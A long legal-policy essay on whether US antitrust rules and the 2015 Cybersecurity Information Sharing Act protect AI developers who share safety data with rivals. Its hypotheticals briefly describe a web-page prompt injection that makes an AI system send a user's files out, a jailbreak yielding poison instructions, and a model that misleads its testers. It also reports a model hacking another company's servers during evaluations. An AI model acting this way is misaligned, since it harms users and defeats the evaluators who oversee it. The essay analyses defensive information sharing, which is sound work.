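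The Department of Justice withdrew the health care statements on February 3, 2023, along with two related ones from 1993 and 2011, according to Reed Smith's *Department of Justice withdraws long-standing health care policy statements* (2023). It considered the old statements "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing", according to the American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*. The FTC followed in July. The agencies had already replaced the licensing guidelines in January 2017. The FTC voted three to two to withdraw the collaboration guidelines in 2024.

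The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission did not withdraw the 2014 Statement when they withdrew their guidelines for collaboration among competitors. In a footnote to their notice, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*, they wrote that the withdrawal does not "withdraw, modify, or otherwise impact" other guidance that refers to the guidelines, and they named the Statement as an example. They added that they stood by their assessment of properly designed cyber threat sharing. A company that shares malware signatures can therefore still cite the agencies' published view.

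The Statement's general premises also have support outside the withdrawn guidelines. The agencies had cited the Supreme Court's *Gypsum* decision for the view that exchanging information can help competition. In a 2010 paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the US government traced the same idea to an older decision of the Court, *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States*. The ranking of information by risk has survived too. McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with SOI* draws similar principles about the age and detail of data from a Department of Justice filing in a private lawsuit over frozen potato products.

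The loss of the safety zones also has very little effect on cyber sharing. Threat data was always too recent and too specific to qualify for the health care safety zone, and the agencies did not rely on that zone when they approved such sharing in 2014. They relied on the data's purpose and content, which the later withdrawals did not change.

AI developers lose more because they want to extend the Statement's reasoning to information it does not mention. They could once have used the collaboration guidelines to support that extension. The agencies now advise companies to consult statutes and court decisions instead, but in 2015 the Congressional Research Service could find no decision that squarely addressed even the sharing of cyber threat information. New guidelines were still in preparation in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

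The 2024 notice also contains two hints about how far the agencies might extend the Statement. First, they criticized the old guidelines for risking "safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes" and for failing to address new technologies such as artificial intelligence. Second, they gave only two reasons for reaffirming their view of cyber sharing: its valuable purpose and the very technical nature of the information. AI developers can make a good case that their sharing has a valuable purpose. The technical nature of the information would help them justify sharing attack data, but it would be a weak argument for sharing evaluation results, because whether those results are technical is a poor guide to whether they are competitively sensitive.

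The TruSTAR letter has a weaker status than the Statement. The Department of Justice still had a page for it on its website in September 2026, but the Department can withdraw such letters. On August 5, 2026, it withdrew a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises shareholders on how to vote. The company had originally said that it would not advise on corporate operations, and the Department objected that it had since moved into consulting. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) advises other companies with old letters to check that they still do only what they originally described. An AI safety exchange could outgrow its description much sooner. A group that began by sharing attack prompts might want to add test results as soon as one member found a new danger in an unreleased model, and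 a letter about the prompts would not cover those results.

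## The antitrust clause of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies that want firmer protection than a letter need an antitrust exemption. Congress wrote one for cyber threat sharing into section 104(e) of the 2015 Act, twenty months after the 2014 Statement. The exemption depends on definitions that Congress wrote with attacks on computer networks in mind, so it covers some AI safety information but probably not all of it.

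### Why Congress added an exemption

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Passes Cybersecurity Information Sharing Bill* (2015), the Senate passed its version of the law on October 27, 2015, by 74 votes to 21, after several years of debate. The law did not begin as a response to the 2014 Statement, and antitrust was only one of its subjects. Supporters argued that tort, privacy and antitrust laws all made companies less willing to share information. A bank's lawyer who had read the 2014 Statement might stop worrying about a federal antitrust case but still worry that a customer would sue over private emails in the shared network logs.

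The fullest explanation of the antitrust clause is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), the report that accompanied the bill in April of that year. The committee wrote that the "specter of litigation" discouraged companies from monitoring their networks and sharing what they found. It also acknowledged that, without the clause, sharing for cybersecurity purposes might be a "potential violation" of antitrust law. The committee sounds more worried than the agencies did in their 2014 Statement, but the two views are compatible. The agencies explained how they would judge an exchange, while the committee was concerned with what anyone might allege about it, since an antitrust case can burden even a company that wins.

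The committee offered little evidence that such cases were likely. Its account of the need for legislation names Sony Pictures and Las Vegas Sands as victims of destructive attacks, but names no company that had been sued for sharing threat information. The committee relied on hearings, briefings and hundreds of conversations with officials in government and business. Businesses had an interest in asking for as much protection as they could get. The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, lists an antitrust exemption among its policy positions, along with protection from lawsuits, public records requests and regulators. It matches each position to a clause in the final law.

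Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives a more specific reason for the exemption: a policy statement from federal agencies does not protect companies from private plaintiffs or state-law claims. The argument is a good one because private parties bring most antitrust suits. The writers have a stake in it, since they helped develop a similar bill for AI. But they concede that the 2015 Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law permits, and they credit it mainly with clarifying the law.

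The antitrust clause attracted little argument in the committee, which approved the bill 14 to 1. The only opponent, Senator Ron Wyden, objected to the bill's weak privacy protections. Four senators attached additional views to the committee's report, but none discussed antitrust. A court deciding a difficult case would therefore find little in the report about the limits of the exemption.

### What section 104(e) protects

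Suppose intruders enter an airline's booking system through a flaw in software that a rival airline also uses. The first airline tells its rival about the flaw and the internet address the intruders used. It also sends a rule that blocks the intruders and lends the rival an engineer for two days to install it. Section 104(e), as it now appears in the U.S. Code under *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, exempts all of this from the antitrust laws if several conditions are met.

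The exemption requires two or more private entities. The U.S. Code defines these to include people, companies, nonprofits, and local governments that supply electricity, gas or water, but not foreign powers. An AI developer qualifies, and so does a nonprofit such as the Frontier Model Forum that passes information between developers. The exemption applies whether companies "exchange or provide" information, so one can warn another without receiving information in return.

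What they share must be a cyber threat indicator, a defensive measure or assistance. The flaw and the address are indicators. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" something on a list that includes a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an intruder in, and the harm caused by an incident. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this list exhaustive, although it also includes "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat" that no other law forbids disclosing.

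The airline's blocking rule is a defensive measure because a company applies it to a computer system to stop a threat. The definition excludes measures that break into or seriously damage someone else's system without consent, so the airlines could not use the exemption to exchange a tool for hacking back at the intruders.

The engineer's work counts as assistance, a term Congress did not define. The 2014 Statement covered only information sharing, so the exemption for assistance goes further than it did.

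The airlines must also act for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. Section 104(e) does not require this to be their only purpose. If the first airline also hoped that its rival would share a fare forecast in return, a court would have to decide how much commercial motive was too much. The committee said only in general terms that it did not intend to protect anticompetitive behavior "under the guise of cybersecurity".

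The information or assistance must also help to prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat to an information system or to information on it. This limit mostly repeats the purpose requirement, but it mentions only threats, while a purpose can concern a vulnerability alone. The difference rarely matters for ordinary software, because telling a rival about a flaw helps prevent the attack that would exploit it. It could matter for a defect in an AI model that no attacker is trying to exploit.

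Companies that share indicators must also protect the information from unauthorized access and, before sharing it, remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat. An AI developer that wanted to share a customer's prompts would have to check them for names and other private details. Recipients must obey any lawful restrictions that the sender sets, so a developer could require a rival to keep a report within its security team. The exemption applies to sharing "under this subchapter", so a company that ignored these duties might lose it, although section 104(e) does not state this explicitly.

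### What section 108(e) leaves unprotected

Under section 108(e), the exemption does not cover price fixing, dividing a market between competitors, monopolizing or trying to monopolize a market, or boycotts. It also does not cover exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists, or "information regarding future competitive planning".

An exchange on this list is judged under ordinary antitrust law, usually by the rule of reason, and is not automatically illegal. If the two airlines compared what they paid for the same security software, the exemption would not cover the comparison, but a court might still find it harmless.

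The list of information does not include output, although the agencies treated output as sensitive in the 2014 Statement. In the earlier example, a steelmaker tells its rivals that malware has shut down two of its three furnaces. Under the 2015 Act, an indicator can describe "the actual or potential harm caused by an incident", so the steelmaker could argue that the exemption covers its report, even though the report helps rivals raise their prices. It would have to show that the detail about the furnaces was necessary to describe the harm. The exemption is less likely to cover its forecast that repairs would take six weeks, because the forecast might count as future competitive planning.

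Congress did not define "future competitive planning", just as Klein had not defined "future product innovation" in the EPRI letter. A narrow reading covers decisions about how to compete, such as a launch date, a price cut or a planned feature, while a broad reading also covers facts from which a rival could infer those decisions.

The difference matters to a developer that reports a flaw in an unreleased model. The flaw is an unplanned fact about software, but a rival that reads the report learns that a new model is coming. The narrow reading fits the word "planning" better. However, the Supreme Court requires courts to read antitrust exemptions narrowly, as it did in *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), which means reading their exclusions broadly. A careful developer would omit the launch date and, if possible, any sign that the model is new. The sponsors of a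 U.S. Senate bill on AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), kept most of this list but dropped customer lists and future competitive planning.

The antitrust exemption does not cover boycotts, which affects small groups. Under section 104(f), sharing information with one company gives no other company a right to similar information, so the members of an exchange can turn an applicant away without breaching the Act. But the exemption does not protect an agreement among them to withhold warnings from a competitor in order to weaken it.

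### State law and the bar on lawsuits

The exemption applies to "any provision of antitrust laws". In the U.S. Code, this term includes the main federal statutes and the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition. It also includes state antitrust law, but "only to the extent" that it is consistent with these federal laws.

Taken literally, this definition would protect companies from the milder state laws but not from the harshest, which Congress can hardly have intended. If a state prohibited competitors from exchanging any security information, for example, the prohibition would be inconsistent with federal law, so it would not be one of the "antitrust laws" and the exemption would not apply to it.

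Other provisions close most of this gap. Section 104(c) authorizes companies to share indicators and defensive measures "notwithstanding any other provision of law". According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the bill also overrides state laws that restrict activities it authorizes. But section 104(c) does not mention assistance, so the airline that lends an engineer may have slightly weaker protection from an unusually strict state law than one that sends a list of malicious addresses.

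Section 106(b) separately requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure as the Act allows. This bar applies to every kind of claim, not only antitrust. If a passenger sued the first airline because the logs it shared included travel records, the airline would rely on section 106(b), because an antitrust exemption is no defense to a privacy claim.

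Section 104(e) gives broader protection against antitrust claims than section 106(b). It covers assistance, which section 106(b) does not mention. It also applies when the FTC brings a case before its own administrative judge, while section 106(b) bars only cases in court.

In the 2014 Statement, the agencies asked whether sharing was likely to harm competition. Under section 104(e), the exemption instead depends on whether the information fits a definition. If a plaintiff proved that an exchange of attack data had raised prices, the 2014 Statement would be a poor defense, because the agencies had assumed that such harm was unlikely. The exemption would still protect the exchange, as long as the companies had a genuine cybersecurity purpose and stayed outside section 108(e).

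The Act does not protect a company whose information falls outside its definitions, even if sharing that information is harmless. The company must rely on the rule of reason and any support it can find in the agencies' 2014 reasoning. Even companies that qualify have only temporary protection, since Congress last extended the Act for one year, according to AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*.

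### Whether the definitions reach AI safety information

Legal writers disagree about how far the Act already covers AI. Felstead sees "some merit" in the argument that AI developers could share relevant research under its existing wording, though he considers this uncertain enough to recommend an express exemption. Just Security takes the opposite view, that the Act deals with traditional cybersecurity and "does not cover the current set of risks". Both describe AI safety in broad terms, and neither works through the definitions, which apply to one piece of information at a time. These are the parts that matter most for AI, from the U.S. Code:

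| Term | Deciding words |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity threat | An action that "may result in an unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or its information |
| Exclusion from "cybersecurity threat" | An action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" or of a consumer license |
| Security control | Controls that protect against "an unauthorized effort" to harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system or its information |
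| Security vulnerability | "Any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help to defeat a security control |
| Incident | An occurrence that endangers a system or its information "without lawful authority" |

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a security control, and a security control as something that protects against an unauthorized effort. Nearly every way of qualifying as an indicator therefore requires that someone lack permission and that the harm be to a computer system or the information on it.

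### An attack by outsiders on a developer's servers

Suppose intruders steal an employee's password at an AI developer and try to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer tells its rivals how the intruders got in and which internet addresses they used.

This is plainly an "unauthorized effort" because the intruders had no permission and copying the weights would breach the confidentiality of information on the developer's system. The legal position would be the same for an attempt to steal payroll records.

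The only serious argument against coverage arises if the report includes extra details. The list of indicators includes a description of stolen information, so the developer can reveal that the intruders took a model's weights. If it adds that the model is unreleased and much better at programming than anything on sale, a plaintiff could argue that these details were not necessary to describe the theft and that they disclosed future competitive planning. Without such details, the exemption almost certainly covers the report.

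### A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards

Suppose an outsider hides a prompt in a web page, and the prompt makes an AI system send a user's private files to the outsider. The exemption very probably covers a report about this prompt, because the prompt is "a method of defeating a security control" and the outsider used it in an unauthorized effort to obtain confidential information.

A jailbreak, in which a user deliberately gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, is harder to classify. Suppose a customer with a valid account uses one to get instructions for making a poison, and the developer wants to send the customer's prompt to its rivals.

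The argument for coverage is that the customer had permission to use the model but not to get around its safeguards. The customer also made the system behave in a way its developer had tried to prevent, which arguably harmed its security or integrity. The phrase "may result" also supports coverage, because it extends the definition to actions that only might lead to an unauthorized effort to cause such harm. Wyden complained that this wording was too broad and suggested "reasonably likely" instead, but Congress kept "may result". His complaint is only weak evidence of what the phrase means, since opponents of a bill have a reason to exaggerate its reach.

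The argument against coverage is that the poison endangers people, while the developer's computers keep working normally. Federal law on government computer security defines integrity as protection against improper modification or destruction of information, and a jailbreak need not change anything the developer has stored. A filter that exists to prevent poisonings may not be a "security control" either, because the definition covers controls that protect computer systems and their information. On this argument, the customer has only broken the developer's rules, and the Act excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

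The exclusion probably makes little difference to whether a jailbreak counts as a threat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained that an action that breaches a company's terms can still be a threat if it independently meets the definition, because it is then not "solely" a breach. The exclusion therefore does not apply to a jailbreak that harms the developer's system, and a jailbreak that does no such harm was probably not a threat anyway. The word "consumer" narrows the exclusion further, since a business that uses the model under a negotiated contract may not have agreed to any consumer terms.

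Some jailbreaks qualify more easily because of what the user wants. A user who asks for help breaking into a hospital's network is using one information system in a way that may result in an unauthorized effort against another. Section 104(e) does not require the threatened system to belong to a company in the exchange, so developers who share the prompt can argue that they are protecting the hospital.

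The exemption therefore probably covers sharing a jailbreak that helps hackers, but probably not one that only produces instructions for a poison. A court could reasonably disagree with either conclusion. If the same wording works for both hacking and poison instructions, the developer has a good case for sharing it, because sharing it helps prevent the hacking.

### A finding that a model misleads its testers

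A developer might discover that its model behaves well when it recognizes a test and badly when it does not. Rivals would want to know, because their own models might do the same.

The best argument for coverage relies on the definition of a security vulnerability. A model's tendency to mislead testers is an "attribute" of software, and the definition does not require an attacker. Security controls can be managerial, operational or technical, so a developer might count its safety tests among them. This is most plausible if the tests decide whether a model gets access to a company's files, because a model that passes by misleading its testers could then leak or delete those files.

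However, a security control must protect against an "unauthorized effort", and no intruder has made one. The developer built the model and ran it with permission. The model's misleading answers made the test less informative, but they did not damage the computer system or expose anything stored on it. The committee also described the information that companies could share as the techniques and malware "used by malicious actors" against their victims' networks. A court could fit the finding into the Act only by treating the model itself as the unauthorized party. The definition of a threat refers only to "an action", without requiring a human to take it, but it also excludes actions that the First Amendment protects, which suggests that Congress was thinking about people.

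The exemption probably does not cover a finding like this, and the argument against coverage is clearly stronger than it is for the jailbreak. The exemption is more likely to apply if the model does something to a computer system. Just Security mentions an incident in which an OpenAI model, during evaluations, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That is a threat to an information system even if no human intended it, so developers could very probably share how the model got in. They could also argue that research into why it did so is part of the "investigation" of the threat, though this would be less certain if the research concerned the model's general tendency to deceive.

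### A score showing that a model can help with weapons work

Suppose an unreleased model helps inexperienced testers complete 70% of the tasks in a bioweapons-related evaluation, up from 30% with the previous model. The developer wants to warn its rivals that their next models may reach the same level.

The exemption almost certainly does not cover the score. The closest wording is "the actual or potential harm caused by an incident" and "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", but both phrases require an incident or threat that involves a computer system, and a biological weapon harms people. The score also describes an ability, while the definition of a threat requires an action. Section 104(e) further requires the information to help with a threat "to an information system". Even if the developer met all these requirements, section 108(e) might still exclude the score because it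 reveals how good the developer's next product will be.

The U.S. Senate bill of 2026 would expressly cover loss of human oversight over AI and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This suggests its sponsors did not want to rely on the 2015 definitions. But it is weak evidence of what those definitions mean, since legislators sometimes spell things out just to remove doubt.

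A high score on a test of hacking skill has a better chance of qualifying for the exemption. Rivals who learn that models can now find serious flaws in common software can repair their own systems and warn their customers, so the developer could call sharing the score "assistance relating to the prevention" of a cybersecurity threat. The objection is that a general level of skill does not identify any particular attack, and that the developer could help others more directly by sharing the flaws the model found, which would be indicators. The score probably falls outside the exemption, but it is the closest of the four cases.

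A developer may want to combine different kinds of information in one report, for example a jailbreak, the hacking score of the model it affects, and the date that model goes on sale. The exemption applies to information, not to whole documents, so it could protect the jailbreak without protecting the score or the date. The developer could send the jailbreak alone, but then its rivals would not know how dangerous the model was or how soon they needed to act.

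## How cyber threat sharing has worked in practice

Copying the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption makes sense for AI only if the exemption led companies to share more. This is hard to establish because companies already exchanged threat information before 2015, through programs such as EPRI's and TruSTAR's, and they don't have to tell anyone what they send one another. The most detailed figures come from a federal program that the Act created, where sharing grew, collapsed and partly recovered while the exemption stayed the same.

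### The federal feed

The 2015 Act required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a way for federal agencies to receive threat information from companies and others. In response, DHS launched Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016, a free service now run by its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If a hospital finds a malicious web address, it can submit the address in a standard format, and other participants' software can block it automatically.

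The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits the service every two years. These figures are from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | No figure |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
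| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume fell by 93% in two years and then rose almost tenfold in one.

Two participants account for most of these swings in volume. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items left in 2022. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, auditors attributed its departure to "unspecified security concerns". The recovery came mainly from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and passed on data from its own users. It supplied 83% of the items in the collection for federal agencies and 89% in the one open to all participants. If those two collections make up nearly the whole total, all other participants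 together supplied only about 1.5 million items in 2024.

The auditors blamed the loss of participants partly on poor recruitment. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* describes a 2024 audit that found too little outreach. The inspector general repeated the criticism a year later.

The feed also had quality problems. DHS OIG (2020) recommended that CISA finish upgrading the system and hire more staff for training and outreach. DHS OIG (2022) found only limited progress on information quality, even though participation had risen.

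Similar complaints appear in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). For this report, the inspector general of the US intelligence agencies combined reviews of seven federal bodies. Department of Commerce officials said many items from the feed lacked the context to show whether they were still relevant. An internet address that attackers used in March may belong to a harmless online shop by June, and a company that blocks it will turn away real customers. A Treasury security team reported that some information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

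Participants who spoke to the DHS auditors called the feed useful and effective, but the auditors had asked 135 participants and only 10 replied, all of them private organizations. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants.

None of these explanations for the decline involves antitrust law. The exemption was in force throughout the period in the table, so it can't explain why participation nearly tripled by 2020 and then collapsed. The figures show that legal protection isn't enough to keep companies sharing through a service they don't find worth the effort.

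The feed's decline is a poor test of the antitrust exemption, because Section 104(e) protects companies that share with one another, while the feed sends information through the government. Private sharing could have increased as the feed declined, since a bank that left the feed might have joined an exchange with other banks.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took a more favorable view of the Act. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between federal and nonfederal organizations. It added that nonfederal organizations previously had no readily available way to share, and that the Act had led to automated tools.

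GAO credited the Act mainly with new infrastructure, which an antitrust exemption alone would not have built. Companies already had some ways to share threat information before 2015. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes a 2013 federal plan that encouraged owners of critical infrastructure to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which collect threat information for an industry and pass it on.

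### Whether antitrust fear keeps companies from sharing

Before the Act, the Congressional Research Service cited the survey, which suggested that antitrust worries kept some companies out of sharing programs. Some of this fear remained even though the exemption should have removed much of it. In the reviews that IC OIG compiled for 2023 and 2024, the Department of Justice reported that some companies still believed sharing could raise legal and competitive issues, including "potential antitrust issues".

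Some companies may not know about the exemption, and others may doubt that their information fits the definitions. A company might also cite antitrust law because that sounds better than admitting it wants to keep useful data from its competitors. The inspectors general did not estimate how many companies held the belief or how much information they withheld because of it.

Only one of the 14 barriers in the joint report involves antitrust. Most of the others concern classified information, incompatible software and poor data. Antitrust probably matters more to companies than this count suggests, because many of the barriers affect sharing between federal agencies, which don't worry about antitrust suits. The Department of Justice also reported that some companies feared business and regulatory trouble if they cooperated with law enforcement, and an antitrust exemption doesn't address that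 fear.

Neither the Congressional Research Service nor the Senate committee had pointed to a lawsuit over cyber threat sharing by 2015, so the fear of liability had little basis in experience when Congress acted.

A lack of antitrust lawsuits before 2015 doesn't prove that sharing was legally safe. Exchanges that cautious lawyers prevented could not lead to lawsuits, and those that went ahead, such as EPRI's, had rules designed to avoid antitrust trouble. A lack of lawsuits after 2015 would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean either that sharing was harmless or that potential plaintiffs expected to lose because of the 2015 antitrust exemption.

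### The Cyber Threat Alliance

Security companies have a stronger commercial reason than most to keep threat information to themselves, because they can use it to make better products than their competitors. An antivirus company that learns of a new virus can improve its software, whereas a bank uses the same information to protect itself.

Some of these companies share anyway through the Cyber Threat Alliance, a nonprofit for cybersecurity companies and organizations. Members exchange threat information through an automated platform and share reports and analysis directly.

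The Alliance requires every member to contribute daily and holds each one accountable. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Alliance member, explains why in *The Cyber Threat Alliance*. In many exchanges, large companies supply most of the information because they have the resources to collect it, while smaller ones take more than they give, and the large companies come to resent the imbalance.

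An example shows why such a rule can work. Suppose three security companies each discover 100 new malicious programs a day, with no overlap. If they all share, each company's product can block 300. If one company stops contributing but still receives the others' data, it can block 300 while its rivals can block only 200, and it can advertise the difference. Each company has the same incentive to stop contributing, but if they all do, each can block only 100.

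If a company loses access when it stops contributing, it can block only the 100 programs it found itself, while its rivals can block 200. Sharing is then in its own interest. An antitrust exemption removes a legal risk of sharing but doesn't give a company any commercial reason to share.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) applies a milder version of the rule to its own exchange, encouraging members to contribute at least 200 malicious samples a day in return for full access. According to AMTSO, nearly a third of the samples its platform received appeared there first. Participants are therefore sharing some new material, although part of it comes from independent researchers and emergency response teams that don't compete with the members.

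A company can make the minimum contribution and still keep a lot private. It can share a malicious file without revealing the software that recognized it, the customer whose computer it came from, or the features planned for next year's product. This probably makes the arrangement more acceptable to both members and antitrust enforcers. Companies can share what they know about attackers and still compete on how quickly and reliably their products stop them.

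Even so, sharing among security companies has been difficult. Ten years after Congress passed the exemption, Michael Daniel, who leads the Alliance, wrote in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (2025) that the industry had talked about sharing threat intelligence for decades. He said it had still struggled to find lasting methods for high-quality sharing on a large scale, especially under competitive pressure.

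The Alliance is the closest match in cybersecurity to a group of AI developers because its members sell security, as AI developers do in part. Few members of EPRI or TruSTAR competed on security, since EPRI's members sold electricity and TruSTAR's came from many industries.

Security companies exchange malware written by criminals, so the comparison with AI is weaker when the information concerns a developer's own product. A daily quota of attack prompts might work in much the same way for AI developers, but a quota of evaluation results would require each developer to regularly tell its competitors about its own models, possibly including unreleased ones.

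AI developers would also have to decide what counts as a contribution. A developer could meet a quota of 200 prompts by making small changes to one jailbreak, and its competitors would gain very little. The federal feed had a similar problem, since it could carry millions of items with no indication of which ones still mattered.

A quota also gives a group a legitimate reason to turn away a company that only wants to receive information, which helps the group if that company complains of a boycott. But a small developer with few users may not see enough attacks to meet a high quota.

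### The lapses and renewals of 2025 and 2026

Congress gave the 2015 Act an end date of September 30, 2025, and did not renew it in time. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates of what followed:

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| Mid-November 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a short extension |
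| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| Early February to September 30, 2026 | In force under another short extension |
| October 1 to December 11, 2026 | In force under a third short extension |

Congress made these extensions in temporary funding bills. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on September 1 that the latest extension moved the end date to December 11, 2026.

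After a lapse, the Act still protects actions it authorized, and information that companies obtained under it, before the end date. For example, a bank that warned a competitor about a virus on September 29, 2025, kept its protection, but it had to rely on ordinary law if it sent the same warning on October 2.

The main obstacle to a long renewal is a dispute over free speech, not antitrust. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to support one without a provision banning federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people post. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he gave the example of the government sending the FBI to Twitter or Facebook to threaten them.

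Paul's complaint is partly about CISA, the agency, which worked on disinformation under President Biden. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the Act. The Biden administration denied that the agency's work had limited free speech. The Trump administration has also criticized that work, but its cyber officials have asked Congress for a straightforward extension of the Act.

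Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. One would make no other changes. The other, introduced during the first lapse, would also have protected companies retroactively for what they shared while the Act was out of force. The House homeland security committee unanimously approved a renewal through 2035 with some changes, but the full House had not taken it up as of early October.

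Supporters then turned to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House version, passed on July 22, 2026, includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. In a November 1 letter, 35 business groups asked the lawmakers negotiating the final text to keep the extension. The Business Roundtable led the letter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also signed it, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

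The groups argued that AI had made the renewal more urgent. Advanced AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have much less time between a flaw's discovery and an attack. The groups wrote that how fast defenders share information "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides".

As of November 23, Bureaucracy Times was still reporting a standoff, 18 days before the Act next expires. If the defense bill does not extend the Act by then, Congress will need another temporary measure to avoid a third lapse.

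The antitrust clause of the 2015 Act attracted little opposition, but it expired with the rest of the law because of a dispute about social media. An AI exemption could also lapse because of a dispute unrelated to antitrust.

### What happened to sharing when the Act lapsed

If companies had shared mainly because the Act protected them, the lapses should have reduced sharing noticeably. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He wants Congress to renew the Act, so he had no obvious reason to play down the damage. But this was one person's impression, and he mostly sees companies that had already committed to sharing.

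The business groups' letter seems to conflict with Daniel's account, since they wrote that the speed of sharing depends on the Act. But they had an interest in renewal, and they were arguing generally about what defenders need, while Daniel was describing what had happened. Both could be right if companies kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections soon.

The lapses were also short. Companies already had their contracts, software and staff in place, and few would dismantle an exchange over a gap of three days or even six weeks. Shortly before the first lapse, CISA told DHS OIG that it had no immediate plans to close the federal feed if the Act expired, although officials thought its volume would probably fall.

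Government cuts make the period harder to interpret. Daniel said that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the previous year, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun adding explanatory detail for only some software vulnerabilities. He blamed both changes on lower staffing and funding. If a company received less useful information in 2026, budget cuts may have been the reason.

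The effect of the antitrust exemption is even harder to isolate. The Act also protects companies from other kinds of lawsuit and keeps information they give the government out of public records. These protections all began, lapsed and returned on the same dates. People who describe the damage from the lapse also tend to group them. American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*, for example, called the 2025 expiry the main step backward for banks and mentioned liability and antitrust protection together.

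The antitrust exemption was probably the smaller of these two losses. The 2014 Statement remained in effect throughout, so a bank that shared malware signatures during a lapse could still expect the federal antitrust agencies not to challenge it. But the bank lost its protection from private antitrust suits and state antitrust claims. The Statement offered no protection if a customer sued over personal information in the shared data. If established members shared about as much without any of the Act's protections, the antitrust exemption alone probably made little difference to them in the short run.

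New exchanges may depend more on the Act's protection than established ones do. Daniel thought the Act's "uncertain status" had possibly discouraged organizations from starting to share or from expanding what they shared. This is plausible, because a company has to pay for lawyers, engineers and software before it gets anything useful from an exchange, and protection that may end in ten weeks is a poor basis for that investment. Exchanges among AI developers are much newer than most cyber exchanges, so newcomers' experience may be a better guide for them than that of the Alliance's established members.

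There is some evidence of legal worry about AI in particular. GAO brought together experts from government, industry and universities for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), and several named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts also told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily. Liability includes privacy, contract and negligence claims as well as antitrust, so an antitrust exemption might remove only a small part of that reluctance.

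Daniel would renew the Act in its current form for a few years to give Congress time to update it for AI. He thinks there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add new ones for threats such as adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

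## Attack and vulnerability data: the Frontier Model Forum and Project Glasswing

Six AI developers exchange attack data through the Frontier Model Forum, and at least three of them now use it to trace competitors who copy their models. Through a separate program, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations an unreleased model to find flaws in ordinary software. These are the closest AI counterparts to cyber threat sharing, and much of the information in them resembles what the antitrust agencies considered in 2014. But the agencies did not consider attackers who are also competitors, or a security tool that only some companies in a market can use.

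### The Forum's agreement

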